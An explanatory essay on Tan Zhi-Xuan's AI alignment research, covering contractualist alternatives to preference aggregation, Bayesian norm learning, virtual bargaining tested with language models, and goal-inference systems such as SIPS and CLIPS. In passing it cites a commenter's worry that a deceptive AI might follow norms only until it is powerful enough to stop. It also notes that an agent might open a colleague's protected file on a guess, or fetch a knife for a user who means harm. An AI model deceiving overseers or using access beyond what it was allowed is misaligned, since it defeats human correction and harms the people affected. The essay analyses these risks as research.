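When many people want conflicting things, it is much less clear what helping them means. Preferentists, following Harsanyi, would maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, which requires measuring those utilities on a common scale. If one bus passenger finds a mask uncomfortable and another would fall seriously ill without it, most people would give more weight to the illness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such comparisons are sometimes possible, but think each one needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. The comparison is harder still when people can't rank all their own options.

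Even with a common scale, an AI that maximised the total would have to infer what billions of people want and plan the world's production to match. Austrian economists made this objection to central planning, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that decentralised decisions can sometimes take exponentially less computation. A planner that only approximates the best total might still do well, which makes this argument weaker than it looks. Their political argument is stronger. AI companies need investors and answer to the governments of particular countries, so no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner has an incentive to build one, and a system with that much power would probably impose its creators' values.

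Adding up preferences also goes wrong on a smaller scale. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence that users would enjoy the chatbot, but poor evidence about whether it should produce the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, and that the judgments of the people most exposed to a harm might count for more, since they also tend to know most about it. A utilitarian could accept both suggestions as practical ways to increase the total, so they are not arguments against maximizing it.

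None of this refutes the warning that any rule other than a sum of people's utilities can lead an AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. In Xuan's view, people and AI systems don't have to satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that an AI must use the sum. But people can still agree that one option is worse than another, and a contractualist AI has to avoid choosing the worse one.

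### Negotiating norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align many different AI systems with norms that people negotiate for each role. They call this approach contractualist in a broad sense, because the norms get their authority from the fair agreement of the people they affect. Self-interested parties can accept norms that benefit them all, so the approach doesn't depend on a benevolent developer. It also makes the discussion easier to join, because people can debate whether assistants should help someone track an ex-partner without first deciding how to weigh everyone's wellbeing.

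People may still fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that AI systems can often follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, disagreement matters little, because each party can run its own system. For the dangerous cases, where systems harm outsiders, they hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards. They also say that aggregating preferences invites worse disagreement, since somebody has to choose how much weight each person's preferences get. That is a fair comparison, though hypothetical agreement also requires somebody to judge what people would have agreed to.

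An agreement can also be unjust. A commenter on the 2022 talk imagined 60% of the public choosing to exploit the other 40%, and pointed out that requiring unanimity would mean never agreeing on anything. Zhi-Xuan had said that the target is what society would agree to, regardless of what it does now, after rational deliberation in which everyone has to justify their proposals to everyone else. In the 2024 paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards Scanlon's test, under which the 40% could clearly reject their own exploitation. The commenter also asked what the right conditions for deliberation would be, and the paper leaves much of that open.

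Another commenter doubted that social science is good enough to design roles for AI. The commenter's example was Confucian China, which couldn't design new institutions to meet the challenge of industrial Europe and went through decades of conflict before ending up with a communist government that the commenter thought had caused massive suffering. Expected utility theory, the commenter argued, at least offers well-understood mathematics. Xuan came closest to answering this in a reply to someone else, which advised introducing AI gradually into roles that people already understand and govern well. That takes less theory than redesigning a society, but it works only as long as AI fits those roles.

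### Teaching agents a society's rules

Many norms are unwritten, so an AI system has to learn them from what people do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a small artificial society to find out whether a newcomer could do this by watching. The setting is a Markov game, in which several agents act at each step, their combined actions change the state of the world, and each agent collects its own reward. The agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Cleaning the river takes effort from the agent that does it but benefits everyone.

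The rules include prohibitions, such as "don't take apples from someone else's territory", and obligations with a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps.

The newcomer assumes that everyone else knows and follows one shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests. Suppose an agent walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land. That would be odd for an agent that only wanted apples, but likely if there were a rule against taking them, so the newcomer becomes more confident that the rule exists. If it sees a theft, it becomes less confident. It updates its belief in each candidate rule ν separately:

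P(ν | a) ∝ P(a | ν) P(ν)

Here a is what the other agents did, P(ν) is the newcomer's earlier confidence in the rule ν, and P(a | ν) is the probability that agents would act that way if ν were the only rule.

In the main experiment, the newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules and had to identify those rules among 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier systems that learned by trial and error needed millions. The comparison somewhat favors the newcomer, because it started with a list of possible rules and a reasonably accurate model of its world.

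The newcomer also learned many rules that the others weren't following. By the end of a run it had found 83% of the five real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it was confident about were real. When the others followed a single rule, that share fell to 6%. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones. Others came from coincidences. For example, regular cleaning meant that nobody ever had to move around while the river was more than 55% dirty, so the newcomer concluded that moving around then was against the rules. Its confidence in one real rule, the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners, averaged only 0.4 because farmers had to chase a cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed.

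Agents that followed the rules collected more reward in total, and far fewer of their apple fields dried up. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then let agents die and replaced them with newcomers. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations faded even when agents lived for 600 steps. One likely cause is that the agents reconsidered which rules to follow every 10 steps and so abandoned some duties halfway through. In another test, three agents that started with no rules converged on a shared set of rules, many of them useless.

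These agents complied because their designers had given them a built-in penalty for breaking rules they believed in. The experiments address how to learn norms but leave open how to make a system care about them. One commenter on the 2022 talk considered this the main problem, because a deceptive system might follow the norms only until it was powerful enough to stop. Xuan replied that the talk was about choosing the right target, which they thought was more crucial than making a system adopt it, though they considered both important. They suggested that they worried less about deception because they worked on probabilistic programs and expected those methods to scale. That offers little reassurance if the system is a large neural network, though the same problem arises for a system meant to satisfy preferences.

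Even sincere compliance might not be safe. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that AI systems with a duty-based morality, including contractualist versions, could pose safety risks, and that safety should come before moral alignment.

### Approximating an agreement

An AI system often has to act before the people affected can negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025), which Xuan co-wrote, proposes that the system should approximate the agreement those people would reach, and put in more effort when the stakes are higher or the case is unusual. Bringing people together takes the most effort. Simulating their negotiation, called virtual bargaining, takes less, and applying a rule that records the result of earlier bargains takes the least.

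Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., and a household invites all its neighbours to a New Year's Eve party, which they are happy to let run late. A system with this information could allow an exception, because the rule is a substitute for the neighbours' agreement, and in this case they agree.

Levine and colleagues offer a formal version based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. The ideal arrangement x has the highest product of everyone's gains compared with having no agreement:

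Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

A product favours balance, so gains of 4 and 4 beat 10 and 1. The system should choose the reasoning method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses.

The order of multiplying and averaging matters. Suppose Ann and Bob can each gain 4 for certain, or accept a scheme with an equal chance of giving Ann 10 and Bob 1 or Ann 1 and Bob 10. Both prefer the scheme, which gives each of them 5.5 on average. But if the system multiplies the gains in each case and then averages, as in the formula, the scheme scores 10 and the certain option scores 16. The system therefore picks the option they both like less, which is the failure that defenders of the sum warn about. Averaging each person's gains before multiplying would avoid the failure in this case.

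Levine and colleagues tried the approach by prompting the language models DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. The models judged 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule, for instance by opening a protected file when the colleague who owned it was unreachable. In half the stories, breaking the rule did little harm and benefited everyone. In the other half, it did more harm and benefited only the rule-breaker.

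The models nearly always answered correctly when breaking the rule helped only the rule-breaker. In the other stories, models that Levine and colleagues told to apply rules were often wrong, while those told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but produced the most text. Letting the model choose its method gave results in between, and seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, most.

The test shows that a prompt can change how a model reasons and how much effort it spends, but it is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is morally right. Levine and colleagues chose the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone, and the bargaining prompt told the models to treat whatever the bargainers agreed on as the moral answer. Breaking the rule was correct whenever it benefited everyone. An agent that took this lesson too far would open the file whenever it guessed that the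 owner wouldn't mind, even though the guess could be wrong.

In June 2026, two of the paper's co-authors, Gabriel and Franklin, suggested a version centred on impartial deliberation. Their commentary, *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, discusses the theory of human moral thinking behind the paper. Bargaining favours whoever can most easily walk away. A large company can usually do without one customer more easily than the customer can do without the company, and a faithful simulation of their bargain would reproduce that advantage.

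### Who writes the standards

AI companies already write standards for the role of an assistant. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives reasons as well as rules. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, an online post, supports giving reasons because a model that understands them should behave better in unfamiliar situations, which is also the aim of enlightened compliance. Xuan told The Cognitive Revolution that constitutional AI was closer to the "minimal morality" they had in mind, the minimum that society would require before allowing a system to operate. But the companies write these documents themselves, and a contractualist standard needs the agreement of the people it affects. A collective version of constitutional AI comes closer to meeting that requirement because it elicits its principles from many people.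 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list both versions among the methods that already move towards their ideal of a good assistant.

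## Inferring human goals by Bayesian inverse planning

An assistant that follows the right norms still has to work out what its user is trying to do. Xuan's technical work uses Bayesian inverse planning for this. The method infers an agent's goals by finding which goals would make the observed behaviour a likely result of planning.

Suppose Leo is standing in a corridor with a kitchen at the left end and a study at the right end, and an observer thinks he is equally likely to want either. If he wants the kitchen, a step left shortens his walk by one step and a step right lengthens it by one, so stepping left costs 2 less. If he wants the study, stepping left costs 2 more. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the probabilities of a step left are:

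P(left | kitchen) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

P(left | study) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the earlier probability of each goal by the probability of the step given that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability that Leo's goal is the kitchen is 0.88 after one step left and 0.98 after two. If he then takes a step right, it falls back to 0.88.

These figures depend on the observer's assumptions. If the observer assumes Leo wanders a lot (β = 0.25), the same two steps left raise the probability of the kitchen only to 0.73. If Leo is going to a bathroom beside the kitchen, and the observer left the bathroom off the list of possible goals, the observer will confidently infer the wrong goal. Costs are unusually easy to calculate in a corridor. In a maze with locked doors, the cost of a step depends on the rest of the route, so the observer has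 to solve a planning problem for every possible goal.

### Why mistakes make goals hard to infer

Suppose β is −1, so that Leo tends to move away from whatever he wants. The same two steps left then make the study 98% likely to be his goal. This explanation is implausible, but his steps don't rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any reward function the observer proposes, some planner would turn it into exactly that behaviour, such as one that ignores rewards and always behaves that way. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer doesn't help.

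When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that preferring simpler theories doesn't help here either. "Leo wants nothing and just does what he does" is about as short as a theory of Leo can be. A theory that reverses both parts of the correct one, so that Leo wants the opposite and pursues it backwards, is barely longer than the correct one. They also argue, less formally, that the theory most people would accept is longer than the silly ones, because it has to record which biases people have and how strong they are.

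An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and no observation can supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people often agree about each other's mistakes and so must already share some such assumptions.

Resource rationality could supply one. It holds that much apparent irrationality is a sensible use of limited time and computation, so the loser in Russell's chess example wanted to win but couldn't look far enough ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that this would work in practice. They thought it would require finding ancestral conditions in which human biases were useful, and assuming that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they aren't.

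Xuan's models don't address where biases come from. They assume only that people try to reach their goals and often fail because they plan just a short way ahead. This is still a normative assumption, and it fits mazes better than much of life. For instance, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and short planning doesn't explain that result.

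### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, turned this assumption into an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). It describes the agent with a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so defines a probability for everything the agent might do. In one of their test games, Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. The program works like this:

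1. It draws a goal from the prior, for example the blue gem with probability one third.
2. It draws a random search budget, which is the number of states the agent can examine before it moves. With the settings used in the main experiments, the budget averages 38.
3. It searches for a route within that budget. The search picks the next state s with a probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus the estimated cost from there to the goal, and γ controls how random the search is.
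4. The agent follows the resulting partial plan, which may end well short of the gem.
5. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, the program draws a new budget and plans again from there.

An agent like this can use its key on a door that brings it closer to the gem and discover too late that it needed two keys.

To infer the goal, SIPS starts with many guesses, called particles, each with a goal and a plan. Each time the agent moves, SIPS multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation under that particle's plan. Once a few particles hold most of the weight, SIPS resamples the whole set, copying heavy particles and dropping light ones. The probability of a goal is the total weight of its particles. SIPS extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end, so it doesn't have to compute a full route to every goal in advance.

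In one run, the agent made the mistake with the keys and its plan failed, but SIPS still inferred the right goal. All three gems remained plausible goals when the agent picked up the first key. SIPS dropped the red gem as a candidate when the agent walked past the door to it, and settled on the blue gem when the agent unlocked the wrong door.

The 2020 experiments compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes Boltzmann behaviour for every goal before observing any of the agent's moves. The ordinary baseline sampled the game's states at random, and in the larger games it often reached its iteration limit before learning anything useful. An oracle baseline received the agents' paths in advance and concentrated its computation on them. No real observer could have this information, but the oracle shows how the Boltzmann model performs when computation is less of an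 obstacle. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's path.

| Game | Possible goals | SIPS | Ordinary baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

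The ordinary baseline did no better than chance in Doors, Keys & Gems, but it beat SIPS in Taxi, which has only 125 states. The oracle beat SIPS in all four games at this point. A quarter of the way along the path, when an assistant would have more time to help, SIPS beat the oracle in three of the four games. In Doors, Keys & Gems, SIPS was right in 74% of problems and the oracle in 44%. In Intrusion Detection, the oracle was right in 94% of problems and SIPS in 65%.

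Xuan's 2024 *Research Statement* describes SIPS as 100 to 1,000 times faster than such baselines. In the 2020 results, the average time per step shows a speedup that large only in Doors, Keys & Gems, where SIPS took 0.86 seconds and the ordinary baseline took 154. SIPS was about 15 times faster in Block Words, 38 times faster in Intrusion Detection, and slower in Taxi.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge the agent's goal in ten trajectories, six of which included mistakes or failures. The correlation with the average human judgement was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the oracle baseline. In one trajectory, the agent set off with one key, then went back for another. The goal inferred by both people and SIPS then changed to the blue gem, but the oracle still favoured the yellow one because its Boltzmann noise model treats backtracking as a random error.

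The pilot study was small, with only eight people. The accuracy tests also favoured SIPS, because its own model of an agent generated the imperfect paths used in them. A fairer test used paths from five real people, and SIPS ranked their true goal first in 79% of cases in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words.

### Goals without a fixed list

In these experiments SIPS chose from at most 20 goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extended it to a version of Block Words in which the agent may be spelling any of 145 to 807 English words. The model proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, much as autocomplete does, and then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the agent's moves. If the agent stacks I on N on K, the model may propose "pink". If the agent then puts a T on top of the P, the model discards "pink",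 because an agent that needed the P wouldn't cover it. In an experiment with 100 people, the overlap between the model's guesses and theirs was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical guesses. A model that checked every word scored 0.31 and autocomplete alone at most 0.32, while the guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44. The margins are small, and the researchers had tuned the model to match these same participants. The saving in computation is more impressive, since the best-fitting version kept only two guesses at a time. But the game comes with a dictionary from which to learn likely completions, and there is no equivalent for most human goals.

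### Adding language

People also say what they want, though often ambiguously. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combines SIPS with a language model in a system called CLIPS. In one example, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", so a good assistant brings three of each.

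CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part and expects the assistant to do the rest. When the person speaks, CLIPS assumes that they have picked a few important steps from the plan and put them into words. For each goal g, it lists the commands c that the person might have had in mind, and a language model scores how likely the actual sentence u would be as a wording of each. In simplified form:

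P(g | actions, u) ∝ P(g) × P(actions | g) × Σ P(u | c) P(c | g)

The sum runs over the possible commands. The language model supplies only P(u | c) and does not infer the goal or make a plan. CLIPS also excludes the assistant's own actions from the evidence. Otherwise, an assistant that had not yet moved might infer that the person's goal required no help.

The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. Suppose someone asks it to unlock the red door, but there are two red doors, and it assigns probability 0.6 to their wanting the blue gem and 0.4 to their wanting the green one. Door 1 leads to the blue gem in 4 steps, but reaching the green gem that way would take 14. Door 2 leads to either gem in 6 steps. The expected cost is 8 steps for door 1 and 6 for door 2, so the assistant unlocks door 2, even though door 1 is better for the more likely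 goal.

CLIPS inferred goals better from a person's words and actions together than from either alone. On 30 problems in a two-player version of Doors, Keys & Gems, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for 100 human participants, 0.55 for a version that used only words and 0.31 for one that used only actions. In VirtualHome, a household simulator with 6 to 12 possible tasks, CLIPS scored 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

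GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images, scored 0.29 in the maze game, where guessing among the four gems would score 0.25. This comparison with CLIPS is now old, and was uneven even then. GPT-4V had to read the maze from a picture and got no worked examples. CLIPS got an exact symbolic description of the maze, a complete list of goals and a planner suited to the task, and its language model got examples of commands turned into sentences.

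CLIPS also checked every possible goal, which would take too long in a richer setting, and it couldn't ask questions. NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025) describes asking for clarification as one of CLIPS's cautious behaviors, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues listed it as future work. CLIPS's rule for choosing actions rewards bringing a goal closer, but not finding out which goal is right.

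### Goal models and safety guarantees

A model of what people are trying to do could also help to show that an AI system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can miss serious failures, and that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. Xuan is one of the paper's 17 authors. Such a guarantee has three components:

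- World model: a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. For a self-driving car, it would cover the road, the weather, other vehicles and pedestrians.
- Safety specification: a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, such as rules against collisions.
- Verifier: a program that proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

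Goal inference could contribute to the world model. The paper includes models of humans and their objectives in its plan for a self-driving car, and describes probabilistic programs as a promising way to write world models. In July 2025, a seminar series on this agenda scheduled a talk by Xuan on inverse planning (Lummis, 2025, *GSAI Seminar July 2025*).

Critics may object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of being safe in reality. With an ε of 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000. The reply is sound, but it leaves long-term guarantees weak.

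They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need one. But humans might not be able to read or check the AI's model.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model should allow for a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier should check the system against each one. Goal inference would then have a smaller role. It could help a car predict what a pedestrian will probably do, but the guarantee would have to hold even if the pedestrian did something else in the set.

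### Goals and costs after the critique of preferences

CLIPS appeared in the same year as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and seems to conflict with it. *Beyond Preferences* describes utility functions and Boltzmann noise as inadequate models of people, but CLIPS assigns a cost to every route to a goal and assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann rule. CLIPS still models people as planning in stages, but it puts the noise back into single actions, which the 2020 paper identified as the cause of the oracle baseline's mistake.

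The conflict is smaller if learning what a user wants is a different job from deciding how to assist. Xuan accepts a simple reward for limited tasks such as buying groceries, and fetching forks is such a task. Xuan also allows a good assistant to use preferences as information without making their satisfaction its whole purpose. A 2025 grant proposal by Xuan, *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, separates the two jobs. One part of the proposed research is about inferring individual users' goals, and other parts are about learning social norms and helping people agree on principles.

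This is a good answer for the research programme as a whole, but CLIPS uses the same numbers for both jobs. It helps the user reach whatever goal it infers as efficiently as possible, and it has no norms that could make it refuse. If a user wanted a knife to hurt someone, CLIPS would fetch the knife. It also can't represent a user who is torn between two goals. It would treat the user's hesitation as its own uncertainty and try to infer which goal they had chosen, even though they hadn't chosen either.

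### Structured models and language models

In a 2022 reply to a comment on their talk, Xuan said that neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit models and rules, had a clear path to scaling and to making money. They acknowledged that this was a minority view among alignment researchers.

The methods did scale. According to the *Research Statement*, SIPS could process 10 to 75 actions a second on a single processor by 2024, and its open-ended version matched exact inference over as many as 800 goals. But language models scaled much further, and the minority view has so far been wrong about economic value. By late 2026, language models are the basis of the AI assistants most people use, and agents built on them complete long tasks in settings far less structured than a maze.

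Xuan's case against relying on language models alone is also dated. The 2025 proposal says that these models struggle to plan reliably and to reason about other people's minds. In *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, their 2025 doctoral thesis, Xuan claims that CLIPS can assist people much more reliably than language models on their own. NUS Computing made the same case later that year using results for GPT-4V, which was already far behind the best models.

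Newer evidence on goal inference is mixed. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes samples of models' reasoning about agents that stack blocks. In one, the model identifies the right goal from the pattern of the stack. In another, the agent picks up a single block, and the model assigns every goal the same likelihood. These few samples don't show how often models succeed or how well the strongest ones would do.

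An explicit model still has some advantages even as language models improve. A developer can look up the probability that CLIPS assigns to each goal and trace it back to particular actions and words. When the system makes a mistake, the developer can check whether the list of goals, the costs or the language model's scores caused it. A language model can also produce an explanation of its guess, but the explanation may not describe how it arrived at the guess.

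The drawback is that somebody has to write the explicit model, which is manageable for a maze but much harder for the open web. Xuan plans to build a web assistant using a new language for describing websites. Language models could do much of the writing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to write world models as probabilistic programs, and *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) takes a similar approach to models of rational agents. People could inspect the resulting models, but their accuracy would depend on the language model that wrote them. To test whether the extra structure still helps, researchers could give a current language model the same symbolic description that CLIPS receives, then compare the goals the two infer and the help they give.
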